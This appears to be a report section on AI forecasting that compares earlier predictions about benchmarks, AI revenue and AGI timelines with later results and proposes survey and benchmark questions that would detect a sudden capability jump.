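Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. Asked what was holding coding agents back, he answered, "Actually making it work" (FutureSearch, 2025). By December, the new agents had impressed him so much that he compared their effect on programming to a powerful earthquake (Twyman, *Daily AI Report from D.C.*). He had changed his mind about the tools within two months, but not necessarily about his ten-year forecast.

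Naam makes the most direct recent challenge to the fast forecasts by comparing them with AI use inside OpenAI and Google. He points out that influential forecasters extrapolate from benchmarks to predict that AI will do tasks worth years of human work on its own by 2027. If the agents in those companies still need help with half of their two-to-four-hour tasks in mid-2027, his argument will look much stronger. The panel's and Metaculus's forecasts date from before METR's report, so they are little help in judging how that evidence should change anyone's mind.

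### How earlier forecasts turned out

Benjamin Todd has compared recent forecasts with what happened, including his own from the expert panel.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32 percent by the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel | 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23 percent by the end of 2026, well above the panel's average | 53 percent by the end of 2025 |
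| METR's time horizon at 80 percent success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4 percent by the end of 2025 | 5.7 percent |

Superforecasters are people with an excellent record of predicting world events. Every forecast in the table was too low, and the two about test scores were far too low. The faster trend of 2024 lasted, but Todd says that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether it would, so he often chose a number halfway between it and the old trend. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledges that its median expert seems to be substantially underestimating progress.

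The panel also greatly underestimated the pace of progress in mathematics. In 2025 its median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. That is equivalent to a constant chance of about 6 percent a year over 15 years. AI appears to have done it within a year, although the Clay Institute has not yet recognised either proof.

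Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now. They were mainly wrong about how well AI would do on tests, and people may need years to turn such abilities into finished work in every occupation. The forecasters' record is a good reason to expect AGI earlier than 2050, but we can't tell from it how much earlier.

Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd finds that events they expected within six months mostly took six to 18 months. Anthropic made one of the boldest forecasts in March 2025, when it told the US government to expect "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes the definition, which includes matching Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines. With only months left, mathematics is the only field with good public evidence of AI coming close to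 that level, so Anthropic will probably miss its date.

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, has been more accurate than many people expected. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, agents would improve gradually in 2025 and 2026, then speed up AI research enough in 2027 for AI to pass human level mid-year and reach superintelligence by early 2028. Agents did improve as described. The scenario projected annualised revenue of $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

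The scenario's pace is harder to judge. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that the world was moving about 65 percent as fast as the scenario. An article in Second Thoughts objected that the estimate was an average based mostly on measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The group itself estimated that AI's boost to coding productivity was only 17 percent of what the group had predicted. By November, the group calculated that AI's speedup of progress at Anthropic was five months ahead of the scenario. Coding productivity and overall progress are different measures, but such a large change in nine months suggests that at least one of them is unreliable.

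The group's own dates have moved just as much. That December, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous model had. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and the November update moved the dates earlier again. Forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes, but when revisions are as large as three years, the next report could reverse the last one.

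Pachocki forecast in 2025 that AI would build useful programs, write books or make discoveries by "the end of next year", by which he almost certainly meant the end of 2026. *This is IT* published the interview on 27 September 2025 without giving a recording date, but the interviewer refers to DeepSeek as a new rival, and the company became widely known in January 2025. AI met even the hardest part of the forecast, making a discovery, months before the deadline, when an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture in May 2026.

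In the same interview, he said it would take a while for models to solve the whole FrontierMath exam. A year later, GPT-6 Astra had nearly solved it. His record is better than the panel's, but he had seen OpenAI's unreleased models and was directing the research he was predicting.

### Does anyone forecast a sudden jump?

Most of these forecasts predict when AI will reach an ability, but not whether it will get there gradually or in a sudden jump. For example, a median of 2050 for AGI is compatible with either 24 years of steady improvement or a breakthrough in 2049.

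Ryan Greenblatt came closest to forecasting a jump. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he wrote that most scenarios in which AI fully automates its own research before 2028 now seemed to involve a fairly large, trend-breaking breakthrough. He thought AI was unlikely to complete month-long tasks 80 percent of the time by the start of 2028, and that even if it did, full automation was unlikely to follow in time.

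Steady progress now looks more likely to be enough. In April 2026, AI had an 80 percent success rate on METR's tests at tasks that take people about three hours. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, so reaching that length would take almost six more doublings. AI would get there in autumn 2029 at METR's original rate of one doubling every seven months, or in autumn 2027 at the rate since 2024, about one every three months. METR's tasks are tidier than real research, so autumn 2027 is closer to the earliest plausible date than to the most likely one.

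The AI Futures Project predicts a capability jump, mainly through accelerating progress. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives during 2027 and AI can automate all white-collar work before 2028, less than a year separates the two. Cotra similarly finds that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the present acceleration compounds. Both projections depend on AI continuing to speed up AI research. Only Pachocki's "avalanche" of advances in pretraining would clearly break the trend, and he called it conceivable in 2027 without giving a probability.

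### Questions that would test for one

A useful question about a jump needs a fixed measure, a deadline and an answer that steady progress would not produce. A question about a trend break could be:

*Will any model released in 2027 or 2028 score at least 14 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index than the best model released before it?*

Fourteen points equals a year of progress at the rate since September 2024 and is more than twice the largest step since GPT-4. Both scores should come from the same edition of the index. A company could also produce this result by holding back its models for a year, so an evaluator with the access METR had at Anthropic should ask the same question about unreleased models.

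A threshold effect in independent research needs a different test:

*Will the best AI score on a secret set of month-long research projects rise from below 10 percent to above 50 percent within three months?*

If errors compound and task lengths keep doubling every 89 days, this rise should take about five months. A rise within three months would be faster than METR's steepest measured trend. Somebody would have to write the projects before AI can do them. Every model would also need the same tools and budget, since a change of scaffold alone added 37 points to Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. Experts should grade the results without knowing whether a person or an AI did the work.

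Public surprise is the easiest to measure, but only if somebody starts in time:

*In a monthly national survey, will the share of adults who think AI can finish a week-long work project without help rise by at least 20 percentage points within three months?*

The survey should ask what people think AI can do, because worry about AI can rise for many other reasons. It also has to start well before any breakthrough and run every month. Otherwise, nobody will be able to separate the breakthrough's effect from that of later releases, which was the problem with ChatGPT.
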